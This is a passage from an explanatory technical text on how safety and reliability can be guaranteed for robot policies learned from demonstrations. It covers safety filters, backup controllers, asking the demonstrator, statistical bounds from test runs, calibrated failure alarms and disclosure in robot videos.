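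Suppose the policy outputs a gripper velocity of 20 cm per second towards the laptop and 10 cm per second sideways. The arm follows velocity commands exactly, *h* is again the distance minus 5 cm, and *c* is 2 per second. At a distance of 9 cm, *h* is 4 cm, so the gripper may approach at no more than 2 × 4 = 8 cm per second. The filter reduces the approach speed from 20 to 8 cm per second and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

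| Distance to the laptop | *h* | Approach speed allowed | Velocity after filtering (towards, sideways) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 15 | 30 cm/s | 20, 10 |
| 9 cm | 4 | 8 cm/s | 8, 10 |
| 6 cm | 1 | 2 cm/s | 2, 10 |
| 5 cm | 0 | 0 cm/s | 0, 10 |

If the filter updates continuously, *h* falls from 4 to about 0.5 in a second and never reaches zero. But if the robot held each command for more than half a second, the gripper would cross the edge before the next update. The calculation also depends on the camera locating the laptop correctly. If the policy's only route to the box passes over the laptop, the filter protects the laptop but prevents the robot from delivering the mug.

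### Safe sets based on what the camera recognises

Ahmed and colleagues wanted a filter for policies that act on camera images, without a model of the dynamics or a list of forbidden states. They reasoned that such a policy works best where it can see its target and the view resembles its training images. To find these places, their software does the following:

1. It shifts and tilts the gripper positions from the demonstrations to generate many nearby poses.
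2. It calculates where the target would appear in the gripper's camera. The visibility score is highest at the centre of the image and zero if the target is out of view.
3. It renders the camera's view of each pose from a 3D model of the scene, then runs that image through the policy's own image encoder. The recognisability score is exp(−*D*²/2), where *D* measures how far the result lies from those of the demonstration images.

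The function *h* is the product of the two scores. Further checks use limits from the demonstrations to remove poses that are too close to the table, too far from the target, or tilted too much.

The filter then works as above, with the condition

∇*h* · *u* ≥ −*c* · *h*

where ∇*h* is the direction in which *h* rises fastest. The paper prints this condition as ∇*h* · *u* ≤ *c* · *h*, which must be a mistake. At the edge, where *h* is zero, the printed version would let the robot leave the safe set and prevent it from moving back in. It also contradicts the paper's own requirement that *h* increase there.

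The definition has another problem. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, so their product can't be negative. A rule that accepts every pose with *h* ≥ 0 would accept all of them, so someone has to choose a cut-off above zero.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated lifting task and on a real arm that picked up a sweet and dropped it in a bin. These are the results for one of two diffusion policies:

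| Setting | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, clean scene | 91–93% | 100% |
| Simulation, cluttered scene | 48–52% | 78–80% |
| Real robot, clean scene | 55–62% | 85–87% |
| Real robot, cluttered scene | 50–60% | 82–84% |

When the researchers combined unfamiliar starting positions, disturbances and new objects on the real robot, success fell to 42% without the filter but was 84% with it. The improvement is large, but its precision is uncertain because the paper is inconsistent about the number of runs. The text gives 20, 30 and 50 runs for the real robot, while the table of results gives 60, 100 and 120.

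The researchers call their definition of safety an **execution guarantee**. A policy meets it by achieving its best known success rate from inside the safe set, even if its failures cause harm. If that rate is 60%, the policy can fail 40% of the time and still count as safe.

The proof is also weaker than the name suggests. It uses a 1942 theorem by Nagumo, which gives the condition a system must meet at the edge of a set to stay inside it. To apply the theorem, Ahmed and colleagues assume a fully actuated robot, meaning one that can move in any direction. That assumption may be reasonable for the gripper, but it isn't for an object the gripper has yet to grasp.

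A robot that stays where it can see and recognise its target can still fail to complete the task. According to the paper's formal statement, a robot that stays inside the safe set eventually reaches its goal, but about one in seven filtered runs on the real robot failed in clean scenes. The method doesn't check whether a grasp is feasible, which the researchers list as a limitation.

### TAIL-Safe

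*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) adds a score for how well the gripper lines up with a good grasp. A small network learns how much weight to give each of the three scores at each stage of the task. For example, visibility matters during the approach, but not when the gripper has to block the camera's view to grasp the object. Subtracting a threshold from the weighted total gives a safety score that is positive when the task still looks achievable.

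A second network learns a function *Q* that predicts the lowest score still to come:

*Q*(now) = the smaller of the current score and *γ* · *Q*(next step)

where *γ* discounts later steps, as before. Adding the scores up, as reinforcement learning does with rewards, would let many good moments make up for one dropped glass. With the minimum, they can't. If *Q* is negative for the policy's proposed action, the software changes the action in small steps in the direction that raises *Q* fastest. SafeDAgger, by contrast, gives control to a reference driver when it predicts an error.

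To learn *Q*, the software needs examples of failure, which demonstrations don't contain. Ahmed and Begum built a visual replica of the workspace from 100 photographs, which took about 20 minutes. They then ran the policy in the replica about 500 times per task, with deliberate disturbances, and about 40% of the runs failed.

On two real tasks, picking up a particular sweet and moving an object to a bowl, success rose from 20–25% to 100%, with 50 runs per task. The filter intervened less than once per run on average, so most of its benefit came from a few well-timed corrections.

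Ahmed and Begum call this an empirical rather than formal guarantee. It applies only while objects stay within 5 cm and 30 degrees of their positions in the demonstrations and the lighting leaves them visible. The replica also doesn't model contact well, and it had predicted success in 8% of the grasps that failed on the real robot. TAIL-Safe has no proved limit on such missed failures, although calibrated failure alarms, covered in the next section, can provide one under certain assumptions.

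"Safe" again means that the task will succeed. This covers some harms, such as breaking a glass through a bad grasp. But a person's hand in the way would not lower any of the three scores unless it hid the object or changed the view enough.

### A certified backup controller

A filter can have a stronger guarantee if an engineer supplies the arm's equations of motion and the positions of the obstacles, as in *Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control* (Kumar, Anand and colleagues, 2026). The paper's software divides the hand's possible positions and velocities into small cells. For each cell and command, it computes every cell the hand might reach next, allowing for disturbances and measurement errors up to a fixed size. It then finds commands that bring the hand to the goal without passing through a forbidden cell, for any disturbances and errors within those limits.

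These commands form a backup plan. The learned motion normally controls the arm, but a supervisor replaces any command that would bring the hand too close to an obstacle or prevent it from reaching the goal. The proof shows that the arm avoids obstacles, stays within speed and motor limits, and reaches a small region around the goal in finite time. It doesn't depend on how well anyone demonstrated the task, because the backup plan doesn't use the demonstrations.

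The guarantee fails if an obstacle is missing from the map or a disturbance exceeds the assumed limit, for example because the arm hits something heavy. If obstacles move, the software has to recalculate the plan while the robot runs, and it can do this only at a low rate. The cells also describe only the hand, so a spill doesn't count as a forbidden state. A resident could provide the demonstrations for such a system, but someone else would have to provide the model and keep the map complete.

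### Asking the demonstrator

An agent can limit risk without predicting danger by acting alone only when it is confident that the demonstrator might take the same action. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves a bound on the risk from such an agent. The bound requires neither a model of the environment nor a list of forbidden states. The agent also never has to restart from a safe position, which matters when a mistake, such as a car crash, cannot be undone.

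The agent starts with a set of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior probability, and updates these probabilities whenever the demonstrator chooses an action. It ranks the models from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least *α* times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

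Suppose one model predicts that a resident puts a mug on the left shelf 70% of the time and on the right shelf 30%, while another predicts 60% and 40%. The agent chooses left 60% of the time and right 30%, and asks her the remaining 10%. If a third plausible model predicts that she never uses the right shelf, the agent no longer chooses it on its own, and asks her 40% of the time.

This rule gives a simple safety property. While the correct model is among the top models, the agent can't choose an action alone with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. If she would never do something, neither will the agent. Cohen and colleagues prove that

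*P*(the correct model always stays among the top models) ≥ 1 − *α* / *w*

where *w* is the correct model's prior probability. A smaller *α* makes the agent safer, but it has to take more models seriously and may ask more often. The probability of asking still shrinks over time. If *θ*ₜ is that probability at step *t*, and there are |*A*| possible actions, then

expected total of *θ*ₜ³ ≤ |*A*| · (24/*w* + 12) / *α*³

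Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. There are 531,441 possible models of her preferences, and *α* is 10⁻¹⁴. If all the models start equally likely, the chance of ever dropping the correct one is at most about one in 190 million. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the agent asked for help an average of 487 times, or on about 4% of the restaurant choices, and no client left.

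Their main theorem also covers events that the demonstrator would cause only rarely. The less likely an event is when she is in control, the lower the limit on its probability when the agent is in control. But this limit falls extremely slowly. With the numbers from the restaurant example, it drops below 100% only for events that the demonstrator would cause with a probability of less than 1/*N*, where *N* has more than 10¹⁹ digits. In practice, the guarantee in this example covers only things she would never do, and even something she would do once in a million times is too likely to be covered. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on *α* and *w* a weakness and don't know whether it can be improved.

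The theorem also requires the set to include the correct model of the demonstrator, which they acknowledge is often unrealistic for a person. If it is missing, the remaining models might all predict the same wrong action with high confidence, and the agent wouldn't ask for help. Ahmed and Begum ran into a similar problem when they trained five versions of a policy and used disagreement among them as a warning. The warning detected unsafe states barely better than chance because the versions tended to make the same mistakes. Those policies weren't the full set of models that the theorem requires, but they are closer to what engineers can build today.

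Asking also suits slow tasks better than fast ones. A travel agent can answer an email an hour later, but someone supervising a robot arm that makes ten decisions a second can't answer in time. The method also chooses from a finite list of actions, so an engineer would have to divide the arm's movements into discrete steps.

The theorem assumes that an action has the same effect whether the demonstrator or the robot chooses it. This could be false if people stand closer to a robot when nobody is at the controls. Also, if the demonstrator spills coffee on one trip in twenty, the theorem gives no useful limit on how often the robot will spill it.

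## What test runs can guarantee

Someone who can't model a mug or list every way it could spill can still run the policy many times and count the failures. They can use that count to calculate a guarantee without knowing anything about the robot, the network or the demonstrations. The guarantee holds only if the runs are independent and take place under the conditions it is meant to cover.

### The range behind 37 out of 40

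In Cowling's study, the ACT policies trained on 100 demonstrations succeeded in 37 of 40 runs, or 92.5%. The true success rate *p* is the share of runs that would succeed if the testing went on forever. The standard exact method, named after Clopper and Pearson, finds the lowest and highest values of *p* that fit the count reasonably well:

- If *p* were 79.6%, 37 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time.
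- If *p* were 98.4%, 37 or fewer successes would occur only 2.5% of the time.

The 95% interval runs from about 80 to 98%. If many people ran such tests and calculated intervals this way, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

However, the 40 runs weren't fully independent. They came from four trained versions of the policy, each tested on the same ten arrangements of the balls. If those ten happened to be easy, the interval would be too optimistic.

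Scoring mistakes also limit what test runs can guarantee. Cowling's operator knew which policy was running while scoring it. A later check against the recordings found scoring errors in 27 of 1,340 runs, and correcting them reduced the number of successes from 473 to 463. An error rate of 2% hardly affects a comparison between success rates of 40% and 90%, but it is too high to support a claim of 99.9%.

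### Failures too rare to see

If *n* runs produce no failures, the highest failure rate *f* that remains plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

After 1,000 runs without a failure, *f* is about 0.3%. At that failure rate, a robot moving 20 mugs a day would still fail about 22 times a year.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free runs needed | Time at 20 seconds a run |
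|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 10 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 17 hours |
| One in a million | 2,995,731 | 1.9 years |

These times don't include putting the mug back. A single failure would raise the last requirement to about 4.7 million runs. Even at one serious injury per million runs, a million homes with such robots would have about 20 injuries a day, so the target isn't excessive.

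Pooling different tasks can make a record look stronger than it is. Lei and colleagues had 1,000 successes in total, but they tested most combinations of task and policy only 50 times each, which rules out only failure rates above 5.8%.

### Bounds for a cloned policy

In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) look for the highest lower limit on the success rate that a small number of runs can justify. They add a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes before calculating the limit, because counting only whole successes makes the limit lower than necessary. With 38 successes in 50 runs, the result falls between the ordinary limits for 38 and 39 successes.

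In tests, a diffusion policy that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink succeeded in 4 of 50 runs when another red object was on the table. The lower limit on its success rate was 3.5%. When none of the other objects were red, it succeeded in 38 of 50 runs, and the lower limit was 64.1%. A user who needed a 60% success rate could accept the policy for the second setting.

People often can't predict which changes will make a policy perform worse. In simulation, recolouring the object and the floor made a policy for picking up a can perform much worse, while recolouring a cube made little difference to a policy for lifting it. Vincent and colleagues therefore require the user to test the policy in any new conditions, and the limit applies only to the environment where the user ran the tests.

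Their method can also use graded results, such as how far the mug lands from its target. It limits the share of runs that miss by more than any given distance, for all distances at once. A standard formula for this adds

√(ln(1/0.05) / (2*n*))

to the observed share, or about 17 percentage points for 50 runs. If 10% of the mugs landed more than five centimetres away, the true share could be as high as 27%. Vincent and colleagues' limit is slightly tighter.

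### When to stop testing

These limits assume that the tester fixed the number of runs in advance. A policy that works 80% of the time will succeed in at least 18 of 20 runs about 21% of the time. A tester who repeats the 20-run test until it gives such a result, up to five times, has a 68% chance of getting one to report.

Sequential tests let the tester check results before all the runs are finished, and require stronger evidence to compensate for the repeated checks. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), one such test reduces the number of runs needed to compare two policies by up to 32%. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to graded results, and *AnyRank* (2026) uses sequential tests to rank policies.

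None of these methods makes dependent runs independent. In the simulated factory of *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a robot does one job after another without a reset, so each job starts in the state the last one left. Treating the jobs as independent tests would make the results look more certain than they are. Moving a hundred mugs in one kitchen on one afternoon also gives little evidence about other kitchens. *Physical AI* suggests that where results vary mainly between sites, testing at more sites may be the better use of effort.

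### Guarantees for new mugs

A resident may buy a mug that nobody has tested the robot with. *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* (Ren, Veer and Majumdar, 2020) proves a bound for this case, assuming that the new mug comes from the same unknown distribution as the mugs the robot practised with.

Behaviour cloning first produces a whole family of policies, each identified by a short code, along with a probability for each code. The robot then practises in *N* simulated environments, and the software shifts the probabilities towards codes that work well. With probability at least 1 − *δ*,

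cost in new environments ≤ cost in practice + √((*K* + ln(2√*N* / *δ*)) / (2*N*))

Both costs are averages. In the mug task, a failed grasp costs 1 and a successful one costs 0. *K* measures how far practice has shifted the probabilities, so the bound penalises a policy that has adapted too closely to the practice mugs. With 500 environments and *δ* = 1%, the square root adds at least nine percentage points. Ren and colleagues use a tighter version to calculate their final results:

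| Task | After imitation | After practice | Guaranteed | Real robot, three sets of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping mugs | 83.3% | 98.4% | 93.0% | 100%, 100%, 96% |
| Pushing boxes, easy | 84.2% | 93.7% | 88.8% | 80%, 87%, 93% |
| Pushing boxes, hard | 74.9% | 86.4% | 79.1% | 80%, 80%, 80% |
| Driving around furniture | 65.4% | 79.9% | 74.1% | Not tested |

*Success rates. The first two columns of results come from new simulated environments. The robot practised in 500 environments for the mugs and 1,000 for the other tasks.*

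In the easier pushing task, two of the three sets of runs on the real robot fell below the guaranteed success rate of 88.8%. Each set had only 15 runs, and the total of 39 successes in 45 is close enough to the guaranteed rate for chance to explain the difference. Ren and colleagues suspect imperfect depth images and small differences between simulated and real physics. Whatever the cause, the theorem applies only to new boxes in the simulator, so it doesn't cover runs on a real table.

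The bound holds even if the demonstrations are poor, because it relies on the practice runs, for which somebody has to define success and supply hundreds of environments. The environments must also be drawn independently, but the mug environments were rescaled copies of fewer than 50 original shapes. This probably did little harm here, since the test mugs came from separate shapes, but rescaled copies are weaker evidence about mugs in general than 500 unrelated mugs would be.

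The guarantee also covers only the average failure rate. A 7% rate could mean that the robot occasionally drops any mug, or that it always drops one particular mug out of 14 and never drops the others. In the second case, the robot would fail every time for a resident who owned such a mug.

Later research has kept the assumption about new environments while reducing the effort of testing. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real runs with many simulated ones to calculate an interval for real performance, without assuming that the simulator is accurate. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) applies bounds from the same family as Ren and colleagues' to reinforcement learning.

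### A blind comparison at Toyota

Comparing two policies can take hundreds of runs. *Physical AI* calculates that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 60% and a 70% success rate requires about 356 runs of each policy. By the same kind of calculation, 50 runs of each can reliably detect only gaps of about 28 percentage points or more.

The Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) is an unusually careful comparison of large behaviour models, which are policies trained on many tasks, with policies trained from scratch on a single task. The researchers trained a large behaviour model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, then fine-tuned it on individual tasks. They ran each policy 50 times per task and condition on real robots and usually 200 times in simulation.

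For each real test, the operator arranged the objects to match a picture overlaid on the camera's view. Each policy then ran from that same arrangement, in random order, and the operator didn't know which one was running. Other people rechecked about 27% of the score sheets and disagreed about success in 2.3% of those runs.

| Comparison with policies trained from scratch | Real robot: fine-tuned model better | Simulation: fine-tuned model better |
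|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the original training, usual conditions | 2 of 3 | 3 of 16 |
| Tasks in the original training, changed conditions | 2 of 5 | 10 of 16 |
| New complex tasks, usual conditions | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| New complex tasks, changed conditions | Not tested | 1 of 5 |

*Number of comparisons in which the fine-tuned model had a statistically significant advantage in success rate.*

With the tasks pooled, the fine-tuned model did better in every setting. It also needed less data. After fine-tuning on 15% of the demonstrations for setting a breakfast table, it completed more of the task than a policy trained on all of them. Without fine-tuning, the large model had no consistent advantage over policies trained from scratch, and it was significantly worse in three of eight real-world comparisons.

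Repeated testing also exposed a failure that a few runs could have missed. In a simulated task that required turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned model didn't move at all in 89 of 200 runs, and it did worse than the policy trained from scratch.

Careful testing couldn't prevent a mistake in the training code that scaled some of the training data incorrectly. The researchers found the mistake after the tests. Repeating the real tests would have cost too much, so they ran a smaller check in simulation. The corrected model did about as well as the original under usual conditions and better under changed ones.

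The statistics also apply only to the networks tested. Training the same policy again could give a different result, and the researchers didn't measure that variation. They warn that many robotics papers may be reporting noise because they test too little. Readers often can't check this, since only 70 of the 113 papers surveyed in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) state how many real-world trials their main result is based on.

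### Alarms calibrated on successful runs

A user can't tell from a success rate which run is about to fail. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, built FAIL-Detect, an alarm that monitors each run and learns only from successful ones. Its best version trains a network to turn familiar observations into values that resemble ordinary random noise. Unfamiliar observations tend to produce unusually large values and so get high scores.

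Xu and colleagues set the alarm threshold using conformal prediction, a method that ranks past scores. In its simplest form, someone records 19 successful runs that weren't used to train the network, notes the highest score in each, and sets the threshold at the largest of the 19. If a 20th successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold and causes a false alarm is at most one in 20. In their version, the threshold varies over the run because some stages of a task normally produce higher scores than others.

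This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. An alarm that went off at random in 5% of runs would satisfy the same guarantee but miss 95% of the failures.

Researchers therefore have to measure how many failures an alarm catches. Xu and colleagues report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raise no alarm. With the best score chosen for each case, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Choosing the best score after seeing the results makes these averages somewhat optimistic. If 95% of successes raised no alarm, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean detecting only 57% of failures.

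Even the limit on false alarms depends on familiar conditions. Raising a simulated camera by ten centimetres during a run caused little trouble. But when the real robots started with a crumpled towel or a towel of a new colour, thresholds set under the usual conditions sometimes raised false alarms on nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues could recalibrate the alarm with successful runs from the new setting, but a resident would first have to notice the change and collect those runs.

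The same ranking argument can limit missed failures if someone records failed runs instead of successful ones. With 19 failed runs, the threshold would be the smallest of their highest scores, and the chance of missing a 20th failure from the same source would be at most one in 20. There would then be no limit on false alarms, unless the scores separated successful runs from failed ones well. Ahmed and Begum's simulated replica produced around 200 failures per task, which would be more than enough, but the limit would apply only to failures in the replica. A kind of failure that nobody had recorded could still go unnoticed.

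Newer alarms work in much the same way. *FailureSpot* (2026) still sets its threshold using successful runs, while *SAFECAST* (2026) changes the training and calibration data to cope better with new conditions. *RESCUE* (2026) argues for judging an alarm together with the action it triggers. This makes sense because stopping suddenly might make a robot spill the coffee it is carrying. An alarm can also be right but late. In one of Xu and colleagues' simulated tasks, the alarm went off when the part slipped from the gripper.

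### When a test record expires

If a resident adds five demonstrations and retrains the policy, her earlier 1,000 successful runs tested a different policy. The same is true if she adds a filter that changes the policy's actions, even one that should make it safer. The old runs can still be a reason for optimism, but she needs new ones to get a bound at the same confidence.

The home can change while the policy stays the same. Suppose the robot succeeds 99% of the time in daylight and 60% of the time after dark. If nine in ten tests take place in daylight, its overall success rate is about 95%. In winter, when it does half its work after dark, the rate drops to just under 80%. The original bound was correct for the mix of conditions in the tests.

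A success rate also does not distinguish between kinds of failure. The tester can count scalds separately if she defines them in advance, and 1,000 runs without one would again give an upper limit of 0.3% on the scald rate. That limit is far too high for burns, and lowering it by testing alone would take an impractical number of runs. Testing with cold water would be safer, but someone would then have to argue that cold water spills as often as hot coffee.

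### What a video leaves out

Most people see robots only in videos, which seldom come with a test record. If a person is operating the robot remotely, the video is no evidence about a policy. Nakajima (2026), in *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures*, showed robot videos to 9,341 people in six countries. Without added information, they judged correctly whether the robot was teleoperated 52.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. They were right about 64.7% of the teleoperated videos but only 44.6% of the others, so they weren't simply too trusting.

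In 43.5% of their answers, viewers also overestimated where the robot could do the task. Captions that disclosed teleoperation and computer-generated images raised accuracy about teleoperation by 2.9 percentage points and about suitable environments by 1.5. The improvement in judging robots' abilities was no longer detectable once the captions disappeared. All the real videos came from Nakajima's employer, the Robotics & AI Institute. People may also pay more attention in a survey than on social media.

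Nakajima proposes a minimum label stating whether a video contains computer-generated images or teleoperation. That label would omit the number of attempts. One successful run, planned in advance, shows with 95% confidence only that the success rate is at least 5%. If a company films 20 attempts and publishes the best, a policy that works 10% of the time has an 88% chance of producing at least one success. A caption reporting 18 successes in 20 planned attempts would let viewers calculate a 95% confidence interval of 68 to 99% for the success rate.
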